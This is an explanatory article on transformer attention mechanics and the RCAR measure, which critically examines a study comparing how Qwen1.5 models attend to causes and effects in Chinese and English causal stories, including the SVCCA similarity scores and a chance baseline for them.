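# How causal reasoning appears in the attention patterns of multilingual language models

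## Attention, causal chains and three meanings of "causal"

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Most current language models are transformers, neural networks in which units called attention heads compute weights that set how much information each word takes from other words in the text. Anyone with access to a model's internals can read these weights, so researchers often look in them for signs of reasoning. When a model processes a story in which a toaster heats, bread toasts and an aroma spreads, its heads put some weight on the words for the cause and some on the words for the effects. With a multilingual model, researchers can also compare the weights for the same story in two languages. *Under the Shadow of Babel* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for Chinese and English using BICAUSE, a dataset of 400 short causal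 stories, and finds that the weights differ. Interpreting this difference is harder and depends on how attention works.

### From text to an attention matrix

Before a model processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. "Toaster" might be one token in one model and two ("toast" and "er") in another. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers.

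Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part moves information between tokens. The feed-forward part transforms each token's vector separately, so it cannot carry anything from one word to another. The vector that the model holds for a token after a given layer is that token's hidden state. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the update for token $i$ at layer $l$ as

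$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l,$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $a$ the output of the attention part and $f$ the output of the feed-forward part. Each layer adds to what was there already. After a few layers, the hidden state at the word "spreads" therefore holds more than the word "spreads": it has picked up material from earlier words too. A head in a late layer that puts weight on that position draws on the whole mixture.

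The attention part of each layer contains several heads that work in parallel. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard computation, in which a head multiplies each token's hidden state by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The head matches queries with keys, and the values carry the content that moves between tokens.

In the example sentence "Heat toasts bread", each word is one token and the numbers are invented. To process "bread", the head takes the dot product of that token's query with each token's key, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. The dot products are 4 for "Heat", 2 for "toasts" and 0 for "bread" itself. The head then divides them by the square root of the number of entries in each vector. If the vectors have four entries, it divides by 2, giving scores of 2, 1 and 0.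 Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) added this division in *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, because they suspected that large dot products would leave too weak a signal for training.

The softmax function then turns the scores into shares. It raises the number $e$ (about 2.72) to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each result by their total, 11.11. The attention weights come out at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. As a formula, the weight that token $t$ gives to token $t'$ is

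$$A_{t,t'} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_{t'}/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_s \exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})},$$

where $q$ is a query, $k$ a key, $d$ the length of those vectors, and the sum runs over every token $s$ that $t$ may attend to. Finally the head adds up the three values in these proportions, and a further learned matrix turns the sum into the head's contribution to the hidden state of "bread".

Doing the same for every token fills a square table, the attention matrix. Each row belongs to the token that the model is processing, and each column to a token that supplies information:

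| | Heat | toasts | bread |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heat** | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| **toasts** | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
| **bread** | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

Every row sums to 1 because each weight is a share, so if "bread" puts more weight on "Heat", it must put less on something else. Column totals can vary. Here "Heat" receives 2.40 in total and "bread" receives 0.09. Columns show how much attention a cause receives, so Wang and colleagues base their measure, the Relative Component Attention Ratio (RCAR), on the weight a word receives from later words.

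Each attention matrix describes one head in one layer. Vaswani and colleagues used several heads because a single head averages over everything it attends to, which blurs information that separate heads can keep apart. The model that Wang and colleagues study most closely is Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small chat model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It has 24 layers with 16 heads each, so every text yields 384 attention matrices, and any statement about "the model's attention" is a summary of them.

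### The causal mask

The three zeros in the upper right of the table come from the causal mask, the rule that a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so they would be there whatever the words were. Vaswani and colleagues implement the mask by setting the forbidden scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which turns them into weights of exactly zero. Singh (2026) points out in *Not All Attention Is Equal* that setting the scores to zero would not work, because $e^0$ is 1 and the forbidden token would still get some weight.

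The rule exists because these models are trained to predict each token from the ones before it, and a model that could attend to later tokens would simply copy the answer. *A Transformer with Stack Attention* (2024) uses the clearer name "future masking". Some transformers don't have the mask, such as BERT, an older model that classifies text but doesn't generate it, in which every token can attend to every other. Nearly all the leading models that generate text do have it.

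In a sentence about causes, a causal mask lets the later clause attend to the earlier one but never the reverse, whichever clause states the cause. In "The toaster heats, so the bread toasts", the words for the effect can attend to the words for the cause. In "The bread toasts because the toaster heats", the effect comes first, so only the words for the cause can attend to the other clause. The hidden states for "The bread toasts" contain nothing about a toaster in any layer, and they would be identical if the sentence continued with "although" or ended there.

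So the direction of attention follows the order of mention. If a head links "toasts" back to "heats" in the first sentence, we can't infer from the direction whether the model has recognised which event is the cause, because the mask rules out the opposite link. The mask also fixes the first row of every matrix, because the first token can attend only to itself and so gives itself a weight of 1, whatever it means.

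### Three meanings of "causal"

The word "causal" has three different meanings when a researcher runs a causal intervention on a causal language model while the model processes a causal chain.

In "causal chain", "causal" refers to cause and effect as a text describes them. The text presents one event as causing another, not just preceding it. "The toaster heated, then the phone rang" reports a sequence but no cause. Models can confuse the two relations, and writers can state either one in more than one order. For this reason, the test set in *ExpliCa* (Miliani, Auriemma and colleagues, 2025) combines causal and temporal relations and presents them in different orders. Saying that a model has learned causal structure in this sense means that its internal processing tracks which event caused which.

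The "causal" in "causal language model" refers to the attention mask. Engineers call a system causal when its output at any moment does not depend on later inputs, and the mask guarantees this. This use of the word has nothing to do with causes in the world, and the mask is the same whatever text the model is trained on.

"Causal intervention" concerns cause and effect inside the model. Researchers change an internal value and check whether the output changes. A common method is activation patching, which copies an internal value from one run of the model into another. Suppose the model's answer to the toaster story is that an aroma spreads. The researcher runs the model on a version in which an alarm rings at the end and stores the output of one head. The researcher then runs the first story again, replacing that head's output with the stored one. If the answer shifts towards the alarm,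 the head's output influences the answer. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes how repeating this procedure over many components can identify a circuit, a small set of components and connections that accounts for most of a behaviour.

An attention head can be causal in one of these senses but not in another. For example, a head that helps the model close a quotation mark has a causal effect on the output even when the text mentions no cause. A head can also put heavy weight on the word for a cause without that weight affecting the answer. Singh warns that attention weights, though easy to inspect, do not reliably reveal on their own the algorithm a model carries out. Barez and colleagues treat interventions as the way to check interpretations based on these weights.

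### The toaster chain in two languages

The stories in BICAUSE all have the same shape: a cause leads to an intermediate effect, which leads to a final effect. Wang and colleagues write each one in forward order, with the cause first, and in reversed order, with the final effect first. Their running example is this one:

| | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| **Forward** | Once toaster heats, bread toasts, then aroma spreads. | 一旦面包机加热，面包就烤熟，然后香气就扩散。 |
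| **Reversed** | Aroma spreads, due to bread toasts, which originates from toaster heats. | 香气扩散，是由于面包烤熟，而这源自面包机加热。 |

After the chain, the model has to complete the sentence "Therefore, if toaster heats, the final result is" or its Chinese equivalent. The right answer is "aroma spreads" in every version.

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 generate the stories and checked them by hand. Their instructions ruled out articles and adjectives, and asked for English subjects and verbs that Qwen's tokenizer would keep as single tokens. This makes it easy to find the column for "toaster" or "heats" in an attention matrix, but it also makes the English unnatural. "Due to bread toasts" is ungrammatical, whereas the Chinese reversed sentence is grammatical, if stiff.

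The Chinese and English sentences match closely but not exactly. The Chinese forward sentence has 就 (roughly "then") in both effect clauses, but the English has no equivalent in "bread toasts". The paper also prints the opening clause in two ways, one with 一旦 ("once") before the word for toaster and one with it after. Under a causal mask, the word for toaster can attend to "once" only if "once" comes before it. The order also changes which word is in the first position, which often attracts a lot of attention regardless of which word is there.

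Reversing the chain changes which words can receive attention from which. Without the connectives (words such as "once" and "then" that mark how clauses relate), the chain has six words. In forward order, five later words can attend to "toaster" and none to "spreads". In reversed order, five can attend to "aroma" and none to "heats". The unfinished sentence at the end reduces this effect, because its tokens come after the whole chain and can attend to all of it in either order. But that sentence also repeats the words "toaster heats", so a head that only attends to earlier copies of a word would put weight on the cause even if it encoded nothing about causation.

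### One model, two languages

A model is multilingual when a single set of learned weights handles several languages. Its developers train it on text in all of them, usually with one vocabulary of tokens. Vaswani and colleagues' translation model similarly used a shared vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German. Developers don't reserve particular heads for Chinese or English, though some heads may specialise during training. All 384 heads in Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat run on every text, and each uses the same query and key matrices whatever the language. If the heads distribute attention differently over the two toaster stories, the difference must start with the input: the tokens, their order, and what the model learned about them in training.

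English dominates most training datasets. Wang and colleagues chose a Qwen model partly because it handles both English and Chinese well, which lowers the risk of mistaking poor ability in Chinese for a different way of processing it.

They attribute the differences to language habits. They argue that Chinese writers normally state the cause first, while English writers use both orders. A model trained on such text would learn to treat the opening phrase of a Chinese sentence as the cause, even when it is not. This explanation draws on linguistic relativity, the theory that the structure of a language influences how its speakers think, and on typology, the classification of languages by structural features such as word order.

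The weights have at least two other possible explanations, learned causal structure and word position alone. Forward order cannot separate these from language habit, since the cause is also the first clause and, in Chinese, the customary opening. In reversed order, the three explanations predict different results. If the weight reflects causal structure, it should follow "toaster heats" from the front of the sentence to the back. If it reflects position, it should stay with the first clause, now "aroma spreads", to about the same degree in both languages. If it reflects language habit, it should also stay with the first clause, but more so in Chinese.

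That last contrast will be hard to interpret because it is a matter of degree, and because Chinese and English differ in their tokens and connectives as well as in their habits. The explanations can also be true at the same time, with different heads responding to different things. Attention weight that tracks the cause would not settle the question either, because the words "originates from" come directly before the cause in the reversed English sentence, and a head could attend to the cause by responding to that phrase alone.

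## How attention to causes and effects is measured

A model's attention patterns could reflect learned causal structure, word position, or language habit. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need stories that differ in little besides language and clause order, and a measure of how much attention each part of a story receives. Wang and colleagues made BICAUSE to supply the stories and RCAR to measure the attention. Some of their choices in both limit how well the results can separate the three explanations.

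### Making the stories

BICAUSE has 400 chains, 50 in each of eight domains: household routine, natural events, school life, healthcare, shopping and retail, workplace activities, public transportation, and leisure and recreation. Each chain appears in two languages and two orders, for a total of 1,600 texts. Every text ends with an unfinished sentence about the final result.

GPT-4 wrote the forward chains from a prompt that Wang and colleagues print in their appendix. The prompt gives a fixed frame for the English sentence, bans articles and adjectives, and limits every subject and verb to one word that is also a single token for Qwen. The verbs must make sense without an object, as in the prompt's example, "Once temperature rises, ice melts, then water flows."

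The rule against objects also means that the cause and the effect are always in different clauses, because nothing within a clause acts on anything else. A sentence like "The heat melts the ice" would put both in one clause, where they would be harder to measure separately.

The prompt also requires literal, real-world events and lists subjects that GPT-4 may not use, presumably to keep it from repeating itself. GPT-4 labels words in its own output, such as the subject and verb of the cause. Wang and colleagues, who are fluent in both languages, checked by hand that the English and Chinese versions matched in syntax and meaning.

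The one-token rule appears only in the instructions for English. For Chinese, the requirement is single words without modifiers or compound forms. The toaster story doesn't quite meet it, since 面包机 ("toaster") is literally "bread machine" and 烤熟 ("toasts") joins "roast" and "cooked". A tokenizer may split such words, so a one-token English subject can have a Chinese counterpart of two or three tokens. The English words may not all be single tokens either. GPT-4 uses a different tokenizer from Qwen's, so it had no reliable way to choose words that Qwen's would keep whole, and the manual check that Wang and colleagues describe was for alignment between the languages.

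### Which words count as the cause

Wang and colleagues divide the texts in two ways. The finer division has 13 syntactic components:

- the subject and the verb of each of the three clauses in the chain (six components)
- the subject and the verb that the question repeats (two)
- the connectives "once", "then", "if" and "therefore" (four)
- the phrase "final result" (one)

This division fits only the forward chains, because the reversed ones have no "once" or "then". It also leaves out 就, the extra "then" in the Chinese effect clauses, so the 13 components don't include any attention to 就.

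Comparisons between forward and reversed order therefore depend on the coarser division into cause, intermediate effect and final effect. The paper defines these causal components in two ways. In the dataset description, each component is a subject and its verb, such as "toaster heats". In GPT-4's labels, each component is a whole clause, including the connective and the comma, such as "Once temperature rises,". The figure that introduces the toaster story also brackets whole clauses.

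Whether a component includes connectives matters because RCAR averages over all the component's tokens. If the components are whole clauses, one of the three words in the forward cause, "Once toaster heats", is a connective, compared with three of the five in the reversed cause, "which originates from toaster heats". Attention to the cause could then appear to fall in reversed order because heads attend little to "which originates from", even if they attend to "toaster heats" as much as in forward order.

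### The eight models

Wang and colleagues tested eight models from 2023 and 2024: Qwen1.5 with 1.8, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters (learned numbers), Meta's Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion, and Mistral-7B. All have public weights, which the method requires because chat services don't normally give users the attention matrices.

Wang and colleagues mainly study Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, which they call a "toy model" for multilingual reasoning. Its design is close to the original transformer, and its small size makes it easier to study than a larger model.

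Wang and colleagues report attention for the 13 components only for Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat. They plot the three causal components for all five Qwen models, but for Llama and Mistral they report only the accuracy of the answers. They conclude that models in general pick up language-specific patterns of expression, but the published attention evidence for this comes from a single family of models, which share a developer and probably much of their training data.

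Extending the attention analysis to Llama and Mistral would also bring back the problem of split words, because those models have their own tokenizers. A word that is one token in Qwen may be several in Llama or Mistral.

### The RCAR formula

For every head in every layer, Wang and colleagues first calculate a ratio for each token $i$ of a component:

$$s_i^{(l,h)} = \frac{\sum_{j>i} A_{j,i}^{(l,h)}}{\sum_{j>i} \sum_{k} A_{j,k}^{(l,h)}}$$

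They average these to get the ratio for the component:

$$r_c^{(l,h)} = \frac{1}{n_c} \sum_{i \in c} s_i^{(l,h)}$$

They then add up the ratios of all the heads in the layer:

$$\mathrm{RCAR}_c^{(l)} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} r_c^{(l,h)}$$

The symbols are:

- $c$ is the component, for example the cause.
- $n_c$ is the number of tokens in the component, and $i \in c$ means that the sum runs over all of them.
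- $l$ is the layer and $h$ the head. $H$ is the number of heads in the layer.
- $j$ runs over the tokens that come after token $i$.
- $A_{j,i}^{(l,h)}$ is the attention weight that token $j$ gives to token $i$ in that head, found in row $j$ and column $i$ of the attention matrix.
- $k$ runs over every token in the text, so that the inner sum in the denominator covers a whole row.

The numerator sums the attention weights that token $i$ of the component receives from all later tokens. The sum starts at $i+1$, so it excludes the weight that the token gives itself. The denominator sums all the weights that those later tokens give to any token. The fraction is therefore the share of the later tokens' attention that goes to token $i$.

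The denominator looks complicated but is always a whole number. Each row of the matrix sums to 1, so adding up the rows of the later tokens simply counts them. If the whole text, including the question, has $T$ tokens, then $T-i$ of them come after token $i$, and the formula for one token becomes

$$s_i^{(l,h)} = \frac{1}{T-i} \sum_{j>i} A_{j,i}^{(l,h)}.$$

So the ratio for one token is just the average weight it receives from the tokens after it.

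### A calculation by hand

Take a single head and a text of five tokens, "Once toaster heats bread toasts", with the comma left out. The weights are invented:

| | Once | toaster | heats | bread | toasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Once** | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **toaster** | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **heats** | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| **bread** | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| **toasts** | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

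"Toaster" receives attention of 0.3 from "heats", 0.2 from "bread" and 0.1 from "toasts", a total of 0.6. The attention rows for these three later tokens each sum to 1, so the denominator is 3 and the ratio is 0.2. "Heats" receives 0.3 and 0.2 from the two tokens after it, so its ratio is 0.5 divided by 2, or 0.25.

If the cause consists of "toaster" and "heats", the head's score for the cause is the average of 0.2 and 0.25, which is 0.225. If the cause is the whole clause, "Once" counts too. It receives a total of 1.9 from four later tokens, a ratio of 0.475, which raises the score to 0.308. The score for the same matrix therefore depends on which of the paper's definitions we use.

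"Toasts" has no score because nothing comes after it, so both the numerator and the denominator are zero. This doesn't happen in BICAUSE, because the text ends with the "is" of the unfinished question, and "is" belongs to none of the components. But the word just before it, "result", has only one later token, so its ratio is a single weight rather than an average.

### What the averages correct for

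Dividing by the number of later tokens keeps early words from scoring high just because more tokens can attend to them. In the example, the column totals without self-attention are 1.9 for "Once" and 0.3 for "bread". After the division, the scores are 0.475 and 0.3. The division also helps when one language needs more tokens than the other for the same story.

The correction is only partial because it doesn't account for how many tokens share the weight in each row. A head that spread its weight evenly would give each token a tenth of its weight at the tenth position and a twentieth at the twentieth. Scores therefore tend to be lower in longer texts, and for later words in the same text, even when a head weights all words equally.

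A component's score is the average over its tokens. Adding up the token scores instead would favour Chinese when a Chinese subject takes two tokens and the English one takes one. Averaging removes that advantage but can introduce a bias against words that are split into more tokens. Suppose a tokenizer splits 面包机 ("toaster") into two pieces with scores of 0.05 and 0.25. Later tokens give the whole word an average weight of 0.3, but its score is 0.15. If the English "toaster" were a single token and received the same weight, it would score 0.3.

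Heads may well distribute attention this unevenly. *Word Form Matters* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a study of how Llama models process words with scrambled letters, cites earlier evidence that the last token of a split word carries most of the word's combined meaning. A head that draws on that meaning would attend mostly to the last token, and the earlier tokens would lower the average. Wei and colleagues add up the weights over a word's tokens instead of averaging them. The sum measures attention to the whole word, while the average measures attention to a typical token in it, so the better method depends on the purpose. Wang and colleagues report more attention to subjects in Chinese than in English. If Chinese subjects do split more often, averaging has probably made that difference look smaller than summing would.

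Neither average distinguishes between the tokens that the attention comes from. In the example, half of the 0.6 that "toaster" receives comes from "heats", in the same clause. A head that links verbs to their subjects would produce this weight whether or not the clause described a cause. Counting only the weight from "bread" and "toasts" lowers the score for the cause from 0.225 to 0.2. In a full forward chain, "toaster" receives weight from its own verb, both effects and the question, while "spreads", at the end of the chain, receives weight only from the punctuation and the question. A higher RCAR for the cause than for the final effect can therefore reflect differences in which tokens give the attention as well as in which tokens receive it.

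*Deneb-Vritra* (2026), an analysis of a model whose inputs contain special marker tokens, uses a narrower measure that counts only the attention from the markers. It compares the share of this attention going to each kind of token with that kind's share of the tokens available. One kind makes up 38.5% of those tokens, so it would have to receive more than 38.5% of the attention to count as preferred. An equivalent for BICAUSE could count only the weight that words for the effects give to the cause, and compare it with what an even spread would give. RCAR includes no such baseline, so we can't tell from a score of 0.2 alone whether a head favours a word.

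### What the sum over heads hides

For each component, the ratios $r_c^{(l,h)}$ fill a table of 24 layers by 16 heads. RCAR reduces each layer to one number, which gives one curve per component whose shape can be compared in Chinese and English. This reduction discards the differences between heads.

Suppose each of the 16 heads in a layer gives the cause an average weight of 0.05. The layer's RCAR is 16 times 0.05, or 0.8. In another layer, one head gives the cause 0.65 and the other 15 give it 0.01 each, so the RCAR is also 0.8. Only the second layer contains a head that may be specialised for causes, or for something that coincides with them. RCAR can therefore show that attention to the cause is high in a certain layer, but not whether a single head is responsible, or which one.

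Wei and colleagues first summed attention over the heads of each layer. In the two smaller Llama models, they found that attention to the form of a scrambled word rose and fell repeatedly from layer to layer. When they examined the heads of the 1-billion-parameter model separately, two heads in the middle layers seemed to produce most of this cycle. In the final layer, three heads that could not be identified from the summed curves attended to word form at every level of scrambling.

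*Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) uses an average very similar to RCAR but keeps a separate score for each head. It also includes the weight a token gives itself, which changes the score for "toaster" from 0.2 to 0.225 and gives the last token a score. The paper uses this average as a baseline, and it was a weaker guide to which tokens a model needs than measures that also account for the values (the content that attention moves).

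Because RCAR is summed over the heads in a layer, it could in principle reach 16 in a layer with 16 heads, although the word "ratio" in its name suggests a share between 0 and 1. The plots for Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat run from 0 to 1, so unless Wang and colleagues rescaled the values for plotting, even the top of the scale corresponds to an average weight of about 0.06 per head. A model with twice as many heads per layer would have twice the RCAR for the same average weights, so the values can be compared between languages within one model but not directly between models with different numbers of heads.

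### Two versions of the Chinese sentence

Wang and colleagues print the Chinese toaster story in two word orders, both normal in Chinese, so it is also unclear which order the Chinese measurements describe. They put 一旦 ("once") first in the section on the dataset, but put the subject first in the figure that introduces the story: 面包机一旦加热, literally "toaster once heats".

The prompt for GPT-4 contains the same inconsistency. Its template puts 一旦 first, but its example of a correct sentence begins 温度一旦升高 ("temperature once rises"), and the sample output and clause labels repeat that order. GPT-4 could have followed the template or the examples, or varied between them, so the paper alone doesn't show which order the 400 Chinese sentences have. The data that Wang and colleagues released with their code should show this.

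If the subject comes first in Chinese, two of the 13 components swap places between the languages. "Once" is first in English and second in Chinese, and the subject of the cause is the reverse. In the invented matrix, the first token scores 0.475 and the second 0.2. If a head had exactly this pattern in both languages, the subject would score 0.275 higher in Chinese and "once" 0.275 lower, only because of their positions. Wang and colleagues report higher scores in Chinese for both words, so the swap cannot be the whole explanation, but it could still inflate the difference for the subject and shrink the difference for "once".

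How much word order affects these scores depends partly on what the model reads before the story. Qwen's chat models normally receive text inside a template that opens with a general instruction, and with it neither "once" nor "toaster" is the first token. Wang and colleagues don't say whether they used the template when they measured attention. If the released data contain both orders, calculating RCAR separately for each would show how much the scores for "once" and the subject depend on which comes first.

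## What the attention weights show in Chinese and English

In Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, attention to each part of a causal story changes across the layers in a similar way in Chinese and English, but most parts receive more attention in Chinese. Wang and colleagues attribute the similar pattern to shared training and closely matched sentences, and the different amounts to each language's grammar and usage. The second explanation goes well beyond what their data can test.

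### Similar curves through the layers

For the forward chains, Wang and colleagues plot each component's RCAR (the average attention it receives from later tokens, summed over a layer's heads) against the layer number. They find the same patterns in both languages:

- Subjects receive more attention than verbs.
- "Once" receives more than "then" on average.
- The subject of the cause ("toaster") receives a fairly even amount in all layers.
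- The subject of the final effect ("aroma") has a clear peak at layers 17–18 of 24.
- The verbs of the cause and the intermediate effect have similar curves, and the verb of the final effect receives noticeably less.

The two sentences match almost word for word and pass through the same 384 heads, so some similarity is expected. Word order could also produce several of these patterns. A verb can attend to the subject before it, but the causal mask stops the subject from attending to the verb. "Once" comes near the start of the text, "then" comes later, and only a full stop and the question follow the final verb.

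The peak at layers 17–18 is harder to explain by word order, which is the same in every layer. It may come from the model retrieving the answer. The question ends with "the final result is", and the model should predict "aroma" next. A head that retrieves the answer would attend from "is" to "aroma", and the same would happen in Chinese.

RCAR can't confirm this because it averages over all 12 tokens that follow "aroma" in the English text (counting each word and punctuation mark as one token). If, in one head, "is" put all its weight on "aroma" and the other 11 tokens put none on it, that head would add only 0.08 to the layer's RCAR. A clear peak therefore probably involves several heads or several of the later words. The attention row for "is" alone would be more informative.

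### Chinese minus English, component by component

To compare the amounts, Wang and colleagues add up each component's RCAR over all 24 layers and subtract the English total from the Chinese one:

| Component | Chinese minus English |
|---|---|
| "if" | +1.585 |
| subject in the question | +1.222 |
| "once" | +1.001 |
| subject of the final effect | +0.995 |
| subject of the cause | +0.805 |
| subject of the intermediate effect | +0.659 |
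| "final result" | +0.612 |
| verb of the cause | +0.058 |
| verb in the question | −0.066 |
| verb of the intermediate effect | −0.134 |
| verb of the final effect | −0.216 |
| "then" | −0.223 |
| "therefore" | −0.241 |

Wang and colleagues summarise this as more attention to subjects and conditional connectives in Chinese, and more to verbs and to "then" and "therefore" in English. The differences are far smaller for the words that receive more attention in English. The largest of these, for "therefore", is less than a sixth of the largest difference in the other direction. The differences (Chinese minus English) add up to +3.681 for the four subjects and −0.358 for the four verbs, and one of the verbs receives slightly more attention in Chinese. Even in English, verbs receive less attention than subjects.

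All the differences are small when averaged over heads. If the published values are unscaled, the +1.585 for "if" averages about 0.004 of attention weight per head across 384 heads. But the difference may not be spread evenly. Two heads that each gave "if" an extra weight of 0.8 in Chinese would be enough to produce it.

Wang and colleagues report no significance test for any of these numbers. A paired test would be easy to run, because every story exists in both languages, and it would help show whether values such as +0.058 and −0.066 are distinguishable from zero. But all 400 stories use the same sentence frame, so even a highly significant result for "if" would show only that the difference recurs within that frame, not that Chinese conditionals in general draw more attention to "if".

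The two largest differences are also in the question rather than the causal chain. Few tokens come after "if" and the question's subject, so their averages are sensitive to small differences in wording. The English question has "the" before "final result", which has no equivalent in the Chinese question. If each Chinese word is one token, six tokens follow the question's subject in English and five in Chinese. A total weight of 0.6 would then average 0.10 in English and 0.12 in Chinese. If the tokenizer splits the Chinese words, this difference shrinks or reverses.

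Text length doesn't obviously explain why the Chinese components receive more attention weight overall. The toaster story and its question have 21 words and punctuation marks in English and 22 in Chinese. Because each token's weights sum to 1, more of the weight in English must go to something outside the 13 components. Candidates include commas, "the", the token itself and, if Wang and colleagues used it, the chat template. This extra weight could be the main difference between the languages in these data, but the published results don't show where it goes.

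The score for "then" is slightly higher in English, possibly because the components leave out 就, an extra Chinese "then". If heads divide their attention between 然后 and 就 in the last clause, the Chinese score would be lower even if the two words together received as much attention as the English word.

### Attention to the cause and the effects

For the three causal components, Wang and colleagues show RCAR as heatmaps (grids in which colour stands for the value). They don't print the numbers behind the colours, so the results for the four conditions are mostly verbal:

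| | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| **Forward** | The cause receives most, then the intermediate effect, then the final effect. | Attention is more even, and the effects receive more than the cause. |
| **Reversed** | The final effect, now first, receives a disproportionate amount. | The change from forward order is milder. The text doesn't rank the components. |

In forward order, the cause consistently receives more attention in Chinese than in English. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model focuses more on causes in Chinese and more on effects in English. Their conclusion ranks causes against effects within each language. The 13 differences above compare the two languages, and they show that the subjects of both effects also receive more attention in Chinese.

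How strongly Chinese favours the cause also depends on whether "once" counts as part of it, a point on which the paper has two definitions. Averaging the published differences gives a rough idea, if each word is one token and the commas and 就 are left out:

| | Subject and verb only | With "once" and "then" |
|---|---|---|
| **Cause** | +0.43 | +0.62 |
| **Intermediate effect** | +0.26 | +0.26 |
| **Final effect** | +0.39 | +0.19 |

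When only subjects and verbs are counted, the extra attention in Chinese compared with English is almost as large for the final effect as for the cause. When connectives are also counted, it is more than three times as large for the cause as for the final effect. Much of the apparent focus on causes in Chinese may therefore be attention to the word 一旦 ("once").

Putting the effect before the cause is the more useful test. In Chinese, attention then shifts towards "aroma spreads" at the front of the sentence rather than following "toaster heats" to the end. This is evidence that causal structure is not the main influence on the summed weights, although individual heads could still track the cause.

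Choosing between word position and language habit is harder. Wang and colleagues report a stronger pull towards the first clause in Chinese, which would fit habit. But they describe the English pattern as "stable" in one place and "more adaptive to structural changes" in another. Without RCAR values for the first clause in both languages, the size of the contrast is unknown.

The appendix has the same kind of heatmap for Qwen1.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, again without numbers. According to the captions, attention in the 7-billion model shifts significantly between forward and reversed order, especially in Chinese. The 14-billion model separates the three components more clearly, and the 32-billion model has distinct patterns in its middle and later layers. The caption for the 72-billion model refers to "highly specialized layer functions" and clearer differences between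 the languages.

These descriptions suggest that the contrast between Chinese and English isn't limited to the smallest model. They can't establish how the contrast changes with model size, and a map of attention weights can't show what a layer does. The 7-billion-parameter model answers the reversed Chinese stories at least as well as the forward ones, despite the shift in its attention.

### Comparing whole patterns with SVCCA

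Wang and colleagues compare conditions with a single number, the SVCCA (Singular Vector Canonical Correlation Analysis) score, which measures how similar two sets of vectors are. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) introduced SVCCA to compare layers of neural networks. Wang and colleagues represent each condition as a table of RCAR values with 24 rows, one per layer, and three columns, for the cause, the intermediate effect and the final effect.

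The calculation has two steps:

1. Singular value decomposition finds the main directions of variation in each table. Raghu and colleagues generally keep enough of them to explain 99% of the variance and discard the rest as noise.
2. Canonical correlation analysis looks for a weighted mixture of the curves in one table and a weighted mixture of those in the other that correlate as strongly as possible over the 24 layers. It then finds a second pair of mixtures, uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

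The SVCCA score is the average of the resulting correlations. For example, if three pairs of mixtures had correlations of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.44, the score would be 0.73.

Wang and colleagues report scores of 0.73 between English and Chinese in forward order, 0.64 between forward and reversed English, and about 0.46 between forward and reversed Chinese. The four conditions form six pairs, so three scores are missing. One of the missing scores compares English and Chinese in reversed order, where the habit explanation predicts the biggest difference.

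The score also leaves out much of what matters for causes and effects. Adding a constant to a column doesn't change the score, so the Chinese cause could receive far more attention than the English one in every layer and the similarity could still be 1. Reordering the columns doesn't change the score either, because SVCCA is unchanged by orthogonal transformations, as Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) show in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*.

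A serious problem with using SVCCA to compare forward and reversed order is that the score can't distinguish the effect of position from that of causal role. If attention depended only on position, the cause and the final effect would exchange curves exactly when the sentence was reversed, and the score would be 1. The score would also be 1 if attention depended only on causal role, because each component would keep its curve. A score below 1 shows that something else changed too, but it doesn't favour either explanation.

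### How high the scores would be by chance

Canonical correlation analysis finds some correlation even between unrelated tables, because it searches for the best-matching mixtures, so a score of 0.46 may not indicate moderate similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that a similarity score can't be interpreted without a baseline for unrelated data. Wang and colleagues don't give such a baseline.

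A simple baseline is easy to calculate for random tables with 24 independent rows, if all three directions are kept. Subtracting each column's average leaves 23 independent directions in which a curve can vary. The squared correlations of any curve with 23 perpendicular directions add up to 1, so for an unrelated curve they average 1/23 each. The other table covers three of these directions. The expected mean squared canonical correlation is therefore

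$$\frac{3}{23} \approx 0.13.$$

The square root of this fraction, about 0.36, is a typical size for the correlations. The plain average that SVCCA uses would be slightly lower. If the 99% rule kept only two directions in each table, the fraction would be 2/23 and the typical correlation about 0.29.

The rows aren't independent, though, if neighbouring layers have similar attention patterns. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019) explain the effect for time series in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*: when neighbouring values depend on each other, a series contains less independent information than its length suggests. As a rough guide, we can replace the 24 layers with a smaller number of independent ones:

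| Independent layers | Mean squared correlation | Typical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 3/23 | 0.36 |
| 15 | 3/14 | 0.46 |
| 12 | 3/11 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 3/7 | 0.65 |

If the 24 layers are equivalent to about 15 independent layers, chance alone would produce the score for Chinese forward and reversed order. If they are equivalent to eight, chance would also produce the score for English forward and reversed order.

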